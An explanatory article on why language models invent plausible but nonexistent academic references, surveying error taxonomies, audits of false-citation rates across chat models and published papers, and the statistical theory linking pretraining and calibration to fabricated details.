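# Why language models invent plausible sources, and how deep-research modes differ from fast chat answers

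## Language models, references and the ways a citation can be false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. When people ask these programs for sources, the reply sometimes contains a reference to an article, book or web page that does not exist. This is usually called a hallucinated citation. Such references have appeared in court filings, government reports and peer-reviewed research.

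For example, the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, accepted a paper on ocean nutrients that cites an article that does not exist. The bibliography credits Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Veretennikov with a 2002 article, "Poisson equation for multiscale diffusions", and gives a volume, an issue and page numbers in the *Journal of Mathematical Sciences*. The journal and both mathematicians are real, and the two have often published together on the Poisson equation. But in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues found no work by the pair with that title and no such article in that issue. Their employer, GPTZero, sells software that detects AI-written text and false references.

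### How a model comes to write a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a reference the same way as any other sentence, starting with the surname, then the initials, year and title. Academic citations follow rigid templates, which *GhostCite* (2026) gives as the reason models can imitate their form so easily.

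The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and judgements of its replies to produce a chat model, which behaves like an assistant.

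A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone. The weights do not contain a separate entry for each paper. The context window is the text available to the model while it writes, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any web pages added by a search. If a paper's title appears in the context window, the model can copy it; otherwise, it has to reconstruct the title from its weights.

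The term "base model" has more than one meaning. In the technical sense, a base model has only been through pretraining. In everyday speech, people also use the term for a product's default fast mode, which runs on a chat model that has been trained further. Specialists use it loosely too. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses "base models" for models that earlier researchers had tested without web search, including ChatGPT's.

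For references, it matters most whether the model had anything to read. A chat model writes a fast answer from parametric memory, without looking anything up. For a searched answer, it first runs one or a few web searches, and the results go into its context window. In deep-research mode, the model plans, searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) similarly divide the products they test into models that handle a single query with search and agents that retrieve and synthesise in several steps.

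### What a citation has to get right

Before relying on a citation, a reader can ask five questions about it. The order matters because asking whether an article supports a claim is pointless if the article doesn't exist.

1. Does the cited work exist? If it never did, the citation has a **fabricated source**.
2. Does the reference describe the work correctly? A reference to a real work with the wrong authors, year or identifier is a **corrupted reference**.
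3. Can the reader reach it? A link to a page that once existed and no longer loads is a **stale link**.
4. Does the work support the claim? If a real source does not say what the sentence cites it for, that is an **unsupported citation**.
5. Is it a good source?

Researchers often use "hallucination" for several of these errors. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a study of how chatbots retrieve medical research, separates three of them: wrong bibliographic details for a real publication, references that lead to no publication, and findings attributed to a study that did not report them. These are, in order, corrupted references, fabricated sources and unsupported citations. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay uses "ghost reference" when the work does not exist and "citation unfaithfulness" when it exists but does not support the claim.

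A link that fails today may have worked last year, so Rao and colleagues look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it holds none. The archive has gaps, so a link to a genuine page that it never saved can be wrongly classed as hallucinated. An invented address sometimes appears beside the title of a real article, in which case the source exists and only the reference is corrupt.

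No citation failure corresponds to the fifth question, because a citation can be entirely accurate and still lead to a worthless source. Tay gives the examples of retracted papers and the output of paper mills, which are businesses that manufacture research articles for sale. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) describe a stranger example they found while checking the proceedings of computing conferences. One cited article did not exist at the place given, but a text with the same title was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The text had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The upload was dated the same day as the submission deadline for the paper that cited it.

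### Cases at the edges

Many papers appear online as preprints before a conference or journal publishes them, and the year, the venue and sometimes the title change in between. Rao and Callison-Burch do not count it as a hallucination when a model cites the preprint of a paper that also appeared at a conference, since the reference is correct for the version it names. Of the 250 quantum-computing papers they first collected, 112 had both a preprint and a journal version. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for software that verifies references, similarly treats a year as wrong only when the normal gap between preprint and publication cannot explain it.

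One NeurIPS paper cites MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, as a 2023 paper from the EMNLP conference. Shmatko and colleagues note that it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, and that the reference omits two of its authors and adds someone who was not one. Differences between versions of the paper cannot explain that author list. Because the paper exists, this is a corrupted reference.

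References like the Pardoux and Veretennikov one are harder to classify because the author and journal are real but the paper does not exist. By the definitions above, such a reference is a fabricated source, however many of its parts are genuine. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) calls this type a "chimeric reference". Its elements are plausible one by one and partly come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, who works for a company that checks citations, gives another example from a published article, a reference that credits T. Holder and co-authors with "Momentum-space topology in materials" in *Nature Communications*. A Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related topics, so an expert might let the entry pass.

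A published reference doesn't show whether a person or a model produced it, but *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) examined references taken straight from models and found the same construction: real-sounding surnames from the field in author lists that match no paper, plausible venues paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. People can make chimeras too. Tay describes a nonexistent article on education governance and datafication, attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suspects typing errors or careless copying, though he adds that the citing papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

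A workable test for telling a badly corrupted reference from a fabricated one is whether enough survives to lead a reader to one real work that the writer must have meant. Bienz and colleagues draw the line in roughly the same place. They file a reference under "rephrased title" when its title is a rephrasing and a similar paper by the same authors appears at the cited location. They call it "fully mysterious" when the location is empty or holds something unrelated and a web search finds nothing similar. Two careful people could still classify the same reference differently, and so report different totals from the same bibliography. For example, İlter found Self-Refine, a real paper, cited with its correct identifier but with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to its title. He counts the reference as fabricated because no paper with that title and those authors exists.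 By the test above it is corrupted, since both the title and the identifier lead to the real paper.

The most common identifier for an article is the DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers. A working DOI link does not prove that a reference is correct, because it can open the wrong paper. Morley shows a reference to an apparently fabricated study of thyroid nodules, whose DOI leads to a completely different article. If the described paper is real and only the DOI belongs to another, the reference is corrupted, and İlter found 30 such references in 50 survey papers. A dead DOI is equally weak evidence that a paper is fake. A typing slip can break a DOI, and the computing society ACM displays some codes in DOI form that it never registered, so they do not resolve even when the paper is real.

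A true claim can have an invented source. For example, a chat model might correctly state that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but cite an article that nobody wrote. Someone who knows the subject may be less inclined to check the source because the sentence sounds right. A true sentence can also cite a real article that never discusses the point. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sets invented references aside and assesses whether each existing one supports the statement, which is a separate question from whether the statement is true.

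### Ansari's classification of 100 false references

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references that GPTZero had found in 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, including the Pardoux and Veretennikov reference. GPTZero's software scanned 4,841 accepted papers for references it could not match to anything on the web or in scholarly databases, and its staff then checked the flagged references by hand. Ansari, working alone, gave each reference a main category for its most conspicuous fault and a secondary category for whatever else was wrong with it.

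| Ansari's main category | What it covers | References | Failure it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Invented authors, title, venue and identifiers | 66 | Fabricated source |
| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented details | 27 | Corrupted reference if one real work lies behind it, otherwise fabricated source |
| Identifier hijacking | A valid identifier that leads to an unrelated paper | 4 | Fabricated source or corrupted reference, depending on whether the described work exists |
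| Placeholder hallucination | Template text that nobody filled in, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | Either of the two |
| Semantic hallucination | A title that suits the field but belongs to no work | 1 | Fabricated source |

The categories fit only loosely in the middle rows. Ansari's partial corruption includes real papers with garbled details, such as MuSR, but his definition also covers real authors credited with papers they did not write. If no such paper exists, the source is fabricated. Conversely, GPTZero's notes suggest that both of the "Firstname Lastname" placeholder entries may refer to real articles. Fabricated sources therefore probably make up somewhat more than two thirds of the list, but an exact figure would require checking the 27 mixed cases individually.

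His 66 percent also depends on how strictly one reads "total". Ansari defines the category as no overlap with any real scholarly work, yet his examples name real journals and conferences, and some carry working identifiers that belong to other papers. He concludes that language models "default to invention, not corruption". İlter, by contrast, tried to trace the pieces of each false reference in a much smaller set. He found that nine of his 13 fabricated references recombined real material and only four had no traceable origin. The two sets come from different papers, but part of the disagreement is surely about how much borrowed material a fabrication can contain and still count as total.

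Ansari presents as a critical finding that all 100 references showed more than one kind of fault, but this was almost inevitable because his procedure assigned every reference a secondary category. The distribution of those secondary faults is more informative. In 50 of the 66 total fabrications, the secondary fault was a title that suited the field. Across all 100 references, 29 had a valid identifier for the wrong paper as their secondary fault.

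He also found one false reference, to a supposed 2022 computer-vision paper, in an earlier preprint, and inferred that a model had picked it up there during training. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper in which GPTZero found the reference are both called NFL-BA, so the same authors probably wrote the preprint as an earlier draft and kept its bibliography.

The table omits stale links and unsupported citations because GPTZero was looking for references that match no real work. Ansari acknowledges that a correct-looking reference that misrepresents its source would have gone undetected. The percentages are therefore shares of invented and garbled references only. Neither Ansari nor GPTZero checked whether the genuine references in the same 53 papers support the sentences that cite them.

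## How often models without search invent references

Tests of chat models answering from memory have found that from about one in ten to more than nine in ten of their references were false. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because the tests differ in field, wording of the request and definition of an error, so a percentage means little without the details of its test. Here, "false reference" covers both fabricated sources and corrupted references, because most tests count them together.

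### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Most were small or mid-range. Naser left out the largest models, such as Claude Opus, and models that specialise in reasoning. Search was off, so the models could use only the prompt and what they had learned in training.

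The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI research on language. For each topic, Naser asked for the most important papers in one prompt and the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025 in another. The instructions were to list at least eight papers and to cite only those the model was confident existed. In a separate set of prompts, Naser supplied candidate papers and asked the model to choose five.

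Software extracted 69,557 references from the answers and looked for each one in the scholarly databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored the closest match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference needed 80 points to count as real, and 41.7 percent scored lower. The share below 80 ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

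These rates probably overstate how often models cite work that does not exist, because many references that scored just under 80 describe real papers with some details wrong. Naser had another model, with web search, check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as genuine. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall rate to 17.4 percent and narrows the range across models to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent.

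But the totals also seem to include references that models merely picked from the supplied lists, which would make the rates lower than for recall alone. When models had to name papers themselves, 74.1 percent of the recent ones and 55.0 percent of the important ones failed the 80-point test. The overall rate of 41.7 percent is lower than both, so the total must include many other references that failed much less often. If the models copied from the lists without error, between about 23 and 31 percent of the references they recalled on their own were false at the looser cut-off. This rough estimate is closer to what a user faces when asking a chat model for sources.

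The lists may also make GPT-5-mini look more reliable than it is. It returned 3,555 references, while every model outside the GPT-5 family returned at least 6,800. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident. But when a model recalls few papers, a larger share of its references are copied from the lists, which lowers its rate of invented references even if its memory is no better.

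Newer models did not always do better. The rate dropped from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Haiku 4.5. The Haiku increase was smaller at the looser cut-off, from 19.2 to 22.8 percent. The larger model had the lower rate in both pairs that allow a comparison by size (Llama 4 Maverick versus Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini versus GPT-5-nano).

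### What happened when nobody asked for references

As a control, Naser collected 3,030 answers on the same topics without asking for references, and none contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that false citations are "induced, not intrinsic", meaning they come from the request rather than a general tendency to cite.

However, the control prompts include an instruction not to cite specific papers, authors or references, followed by a second instruction not to provide citations. The result therefore shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite, but not what they do when someone asks an ordinary question without mentioning sources. The software also applied a stricter definition of a citation to these answers. It required at least two of three elements: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers, so "Smith (2019)" alone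 would not have counted.

The wording of the request seems to matter. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. Asking for fewer citations may therefore remove false references but leave unreliable statements in place. The sample is small, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the systems could search.

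### Two other tests

*GhostCite* tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. Its prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade apologies and empty lists, so a model that followed the instructions could not say it had run out of papers. Of the 331,809 references the models produced, 50.3 percent were false. The rate ranged from 14.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

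Those figures combine runs with and without online search. Without search, the range was almost the same, from 14.7 to 95.3 percent. Switching search on made little difference to most models, though GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. This is weak evidence that search does not help, because the researchers reached the models through an intermediary service whose search setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools. The setting also turned on step-by-step reasoning, so the researchers could not separate the two effects.

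Results varied even more in a test of consumer chatbots. For *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025), Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of each of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five subjects, as a student writing a final project might. Of the 400 references, 26.5 percent were fully correct, 33.8 percent were real but had errors, and 39.8 percent were wrong or fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek fabricated none, while all 50 from Copilot were false. In every subject, Copilot credited M. L. Green and T. J. Brown with a 2013 article in volume 27, issue 4, pages 201 to 215, changing only the title and the journal.

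The chatbot test dates from February 2025. The paper lists the model behind each product but does not say whether search was on, and Perplexity, which had a rate of 72 percent, is a search product. The results therefore cannot be treated as rates for models working without search.

| Test | Systems | Request | False references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | 10 mostly small or mid-range models, search off | At least eight papers from memory, or five from a list | 11.4–56.8%; 9.3–23.8% with looser matching |
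| *GhostCite*, runs without search | 13 models from 2024 and 2025 | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 papers | 14.7–95.3% |
| Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | 8 free chatbots, search setting not given | Ten references per subject | 0–100% |

None of these tests includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so the rates may not hold for the newest models.

### Why the rates differ

Two models appear in both large tests, and their rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 28.9 percent in Naser's audit and 14.7 percent in the *GhostCite* runs without search. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower rate in Naser's audit (33.5 percent) than in *GhostCite* (44.2 percent). Because the two models' rates differ in opposite directions, no single correction could reconcile the results.

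One reason is that the tests define errors differently. *GhostCite* compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The same reference could fail under Naser's score, which includes authors and year. A 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, which Naser recounts, found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Nine of Naser's ten much newer models have strict rates above 18 percent, but this does not mean that models have got worse, because Walters and Wilder checked the references by hand and reported wholly invented works separately.

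False rates are even harder to measure when software can neither confirm nor rule out some references. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* counts such references separately, as unresolved. For Claude Sonnet, an older model, 38.1 percent of references matched a real work, 15.7 percent were fabricated and 46.2 percent were unresolved. Its false rate is 15.7 percent if none of the unresolved references are counted as false, and 61.9 percent if all of them are. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references from all the models by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain.

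Some of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the databases, which may all lack a genuine book chapter or regional journal article. Of 75 references that Naser's software classed as false, 8 turned out to be real. *GhostCite* also falls back on a general web search, and a manual check of 400 references that it marked invalid found only 8 to be valid.

How often models invent references depends heavily on the field. In Naser's audit, the rate was 26.6 percent for AI language research and 50.1 percent for structural engineering. Even within computer science, the average across the *GhostCite* models ranged from 28.8 percent for language research to 80.2 percent for digital libraries. Naser attributes the difference to AI researchers posting much of their work openly online, where it can enter training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Consistent with this,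 77 to 92 percent of confirmed references were open access, depending on the model. They were also typically cited far more than the average paper in their field.

Models cite recent papers less accurately than old ones. In *GhostCite*, 27.6 percent of the references dated 2000 were false, compared with 98.8 percent of those dated 2025. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* found a similar effect when its prompts limited references to a range of years, usually about five, ending in 2025. With that limit, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a real work dropped from 38.1 to 11.9 percent, even though almost all the references still carried a year within the range.

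The rate of false references also depends on the type of source. In the eight-chatbot test, 78 percent of journal article references were false, compared with 12.9 percent of book references. Grok and DeepSeek mostly recommended books, many of them standard textbooks, which helps explain why neither fabricated any references. A chatbot can choose books when asked for ten references in cardiology, but not when asked for recent studies of a particular treatment.

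The evidence is mixed on whether asking for more references raises the share that are false. *GhostCite* found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30. In the other study, when the prompt changed from asking for five references to asking for a survey with eight, Claude Sonnet's share of matched references rose from 38.1 to 47.5 percent, while that of Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, fell from 9.0 to 2.0 percent. The survey prompt also asked for several groups of approaches, so the number of references was not the only change. Asking for a longer list probably leads to more false references once a model runs out of papers it can recall, which happens sooner for some models and topics than for others.

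Real references also recur more often than invented ones. When one of Naser's models produced a reference in only one of three repetitions, the reference matched a real work 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent when it appeared at least twice. Of the titles that at least three models produced, 95.6 percent were real. The supplied lists may inflate these numbers, since models that choose from the same list will often agree on real papers. But *GhostCite*, which gave its models no such lists, also found that valid titles recurred across runs much more often than false ones.

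### How many false references reach print

Rates in published papers are far lower, because authors find many references without a chatbot and check some of the ones a chatbot suggests. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

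At that scale nobody can inspect every suspicious entry, and some genuine references will always fail to match a database. The researchers measured how the share of unmatched references changed over time. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, removed entries that did not look academic, corrected badly extracted titles and tried again, then searched Google Scholar. The share that still had no match was fairly stable until late 2022. They treated that level as the ordinary error rate and attributed the later excess to language models. For example, if 1 percent of references had no match before chatbots and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, they would count 0.4 percent of references as hallucinated.

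By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, though this figure is less exact than it looks because the last four months are projected. The method cannot identify which individual references are false.

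The subtraction is accurate only if ordinary errors would have stayed level without language models. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which supports the link to AI. The estimate may well be too low, because an invented paper could count as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. The estimate also doesn't isolate references that models produced from memory. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed.

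Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than a tenth, were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

Zhao and colleagues used 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected to estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references get through moderation. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and they probably reject many of these manuscripts for other faults.

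Journal review seems to remove even less from the papers it accepts. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. This comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected. One editor told Naddaf and Quill (2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*) that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Grounded AI, the citation-checking company where Morley works, told them that its tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. The company sells this screening to publishers, so it has an interest in the comparison, but both accounts suggest that journals stop more false references by rejecting papers than by correcting them.

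Naddaf and Quill also estimate how many publications contain apparently invented references. Grounded AI's software screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 of them cited something that did not seem to exist. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from that year would be affected. The sample came from five large publishers, and the team did not check every flagged publication.

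The number of papers with false references rose quickly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which specialise in language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three ACL conferences held in both 2024 and 2025, and found at least one false reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, 3.7 percent of papers were affected. Software had flagged 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed one in ten. The study looked mainly at references that mentioned ACL venues or arXiv, so it could have missed others.

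### Why a false reference does not prove AI use

False references are older than chatbots. *GhostCite* also reports a check of 56,381 conference papers. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of that year's papers had an invalid reference, and in 2025 the figure rose to 1.61 percent. One paper from a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference. The researchers searched the complete 2021 proceedings and found no such paper.

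Authors can also copy an error from a source they trust. Sixteen papers in the *GhostCite* sample cite AugMix, a real method for training image classifiers, under the same wrong title. *GhostCite* found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, returns that title. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on attacks against language models. Anyone who exported the entry would have added a fabricated source without using AI, even if a model had originally invented it. In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, 41.5 percent said they had pasted in ready-made references without checking them.

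A sharp rise across thousands of papers is good evidence that AI is involved, but it doesn't prove that AI was involved in any particular case. Sometimes an author confirms it. In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dentistry paper had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

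## Why training produces references that fit but do not exist

A language model learns patterns from its training text. The format of a reference hardly varies and appears there millions of times. But no rule connects a discovery to the surname of the person who published it, or to the page on which the article begins. A model can reproduce such details reliably only if it has memorised them, and they may appear in the training text only once.

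### What a model can guess and what it must remember

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer listed a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10. The article does not exist, but Niimi traced the journal, some of the surnames and the opening words of the title to different real publications.

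Knowing the topic makes it much easier to write a plausible title. Marketing researchers often discuss RFM together with customer lifetime value (CLV), and many academic titles have a colon in the middle. A model that has learned these patterns can write a title that suits the field. To reproduce a real title word for word, it must have memorized that title, because thousands of others were possible.

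The journal is easier to guess, since only a few journals publish much on a narrow topic. The topic also limits the year to the period when people were working on it. Many journals publish one volume a year, so the year often determines the volume. Pages 1–10 are a reasonable guess for the first article in a volume, but a model can't infer from the topic that another article runs from page 217 to page 229.

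A model can learn which surnames are common in a field, but it cannot deduce who wrote a particular paper or in what order their names appear. A DOI is only partly predictable. It begins with a code for the publisher, and arXiv builds its DOIs from the preprint's number, but many publishers add a string that can't be worked out from the rest of the reference.

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but contained mistakes, and 17 matched no paper. Among the references with mistakes, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as the papers' citation counts rose. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes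 this to titles and first authors appearing in all kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

The accuracy of the year showed no relation to citation count, and Niimi concludes that the model guesses the year from the topic. But the prompt may be partly responsible for the wrong years, because it asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the real ones are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

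A language model can blend even a very well-known paper with similar ones. GPT-4.1 attached the wrong title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", to the author list of a 2020 article on generative adversarial networks that had 19,612 citations. The lead author also has a 2014 paper with almost the same title as the 2020 article, and several surveys of the subject use similar wording.

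### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training text is true. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument is that a model that writes only valid statements must separate them from the invalid ones it could have written, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid.

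"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows how to use any base model to judge whether a statement is valid. First, all the plausible statements of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, are divided into valid ones and errors. Half the judge's test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability higher than one divided by the number of possible errors.

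If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a fairly high probability, so the model will also write it fairly often. Because only half the test items are errors, each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when writing as to the judge's error rate.

Suppose instead that the judge rejects a valid statement. The model then gives a low probability to something that real text contains. Since probabilities add up to one, a calibrated model must give the missing probability to other low-probability statements. Nearly all of those are errors, because there are usually far more ways to get a fact wrong than right.

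Together, these two cases give the following bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the judge's threshold of 1 in 364, so the judge rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about the valid half of the test, a misjudgement rate of 50 percent. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 shows that the model's error rate is at least 99.7 percent, which is also how often a random guess among 365 dates is wrong.

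### Facts that the training text contains only once

The bound is useful only if we can estimate how often the judge will be wrong. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. In the same way, the share of training items whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of how often the model will face a fact it has never seen.

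The model cannot do better than chance on those unseen facts. Its error rate is therefore at least about the share of items seen once. The full statement, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, subtracts three corrections:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (possible errors) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training items, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term with N, about 0.005 for a billion items, allows for chance variation in which items entered the training text. If 20 percent of a billion birthday items appear once, a perfectly calibrated base model must get at least 19 percent of birthdays wrong.

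| Training items | Sampling correction | Lowest possible error rate if 20% appear once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 19% |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | No limit |

With 10,000 items and a seen-once share of 20 percent, the correction is larger than the share it is subtracted from, so the bound does not establish a minimum error rate. At the same share, the bound rises above zero only with more than roughly 300,000 items. Smaller collections may still produce errors, but this formula does not show that they do.

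Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the seen-once share, so the bound is close to the best possible. That model memorises every fact it has seen and guesses at random about the rest. It answers "I don't know" exactly as often as its training text does, which for references is hardly ever, because bibliographies do not include entries for forgotten sources.

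Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, false output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows false output to stay below the seen-once share because the models also became less calibrated.

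They then made models overconfident on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, which they trained on invented biographies, repeating 5 percent of the examples late in training cut false statements by about 40 percent. The seen-once share stayed the same, so this result supports a link between calibration and invention. But late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Those models improved by 8 to 10 percent when the repetition came early instead. All the models were small. The two people who first proved the seen-once bound reviewed the paper for the journal.

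### Are base models calibrated?

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so it implies errors only for a model that is fairly well calibrated. There is good reason to expect this of a base model, because pretraining keeps making changes that improve its predictions of the training text. If the model gives 70 percent probability to a group of answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions. The bound also needs only a mild form of calibration, in which the share of statements above the judge's threshold is about the same in the model's output as in real text.

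Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model's confidence was 70 percent. Base models were usually well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. The questions covered mathematics and general knowledge, so the result may not extend to references.

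A base model can be perfectly calibrated and still write a false reference. For example, it might spread its probability over hundreds of possible author lists and give none of them more than 2 percent. The software still picks one token after another until it has a complete list, which will almost certainly be wrong. The reader can't tell from the text how low the probability was.

Further training often weakens calibration. In one set of three related models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on sample conversations did little harm, but training on preferences between answers made the model clearly miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions. Chat training raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average but calibration error by 13.1 percent, and the special formatting that marks a conversation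 added a little more error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the weaker calibration to developers, who generally do not measure calibration and so do not train for it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. It would be a poorly calibrated model of ordinary text, which contains many statements the program would never produce. Chat models could move toward this behavior, but the loss of calibration that researchers observe in them is mostly overconfidence, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

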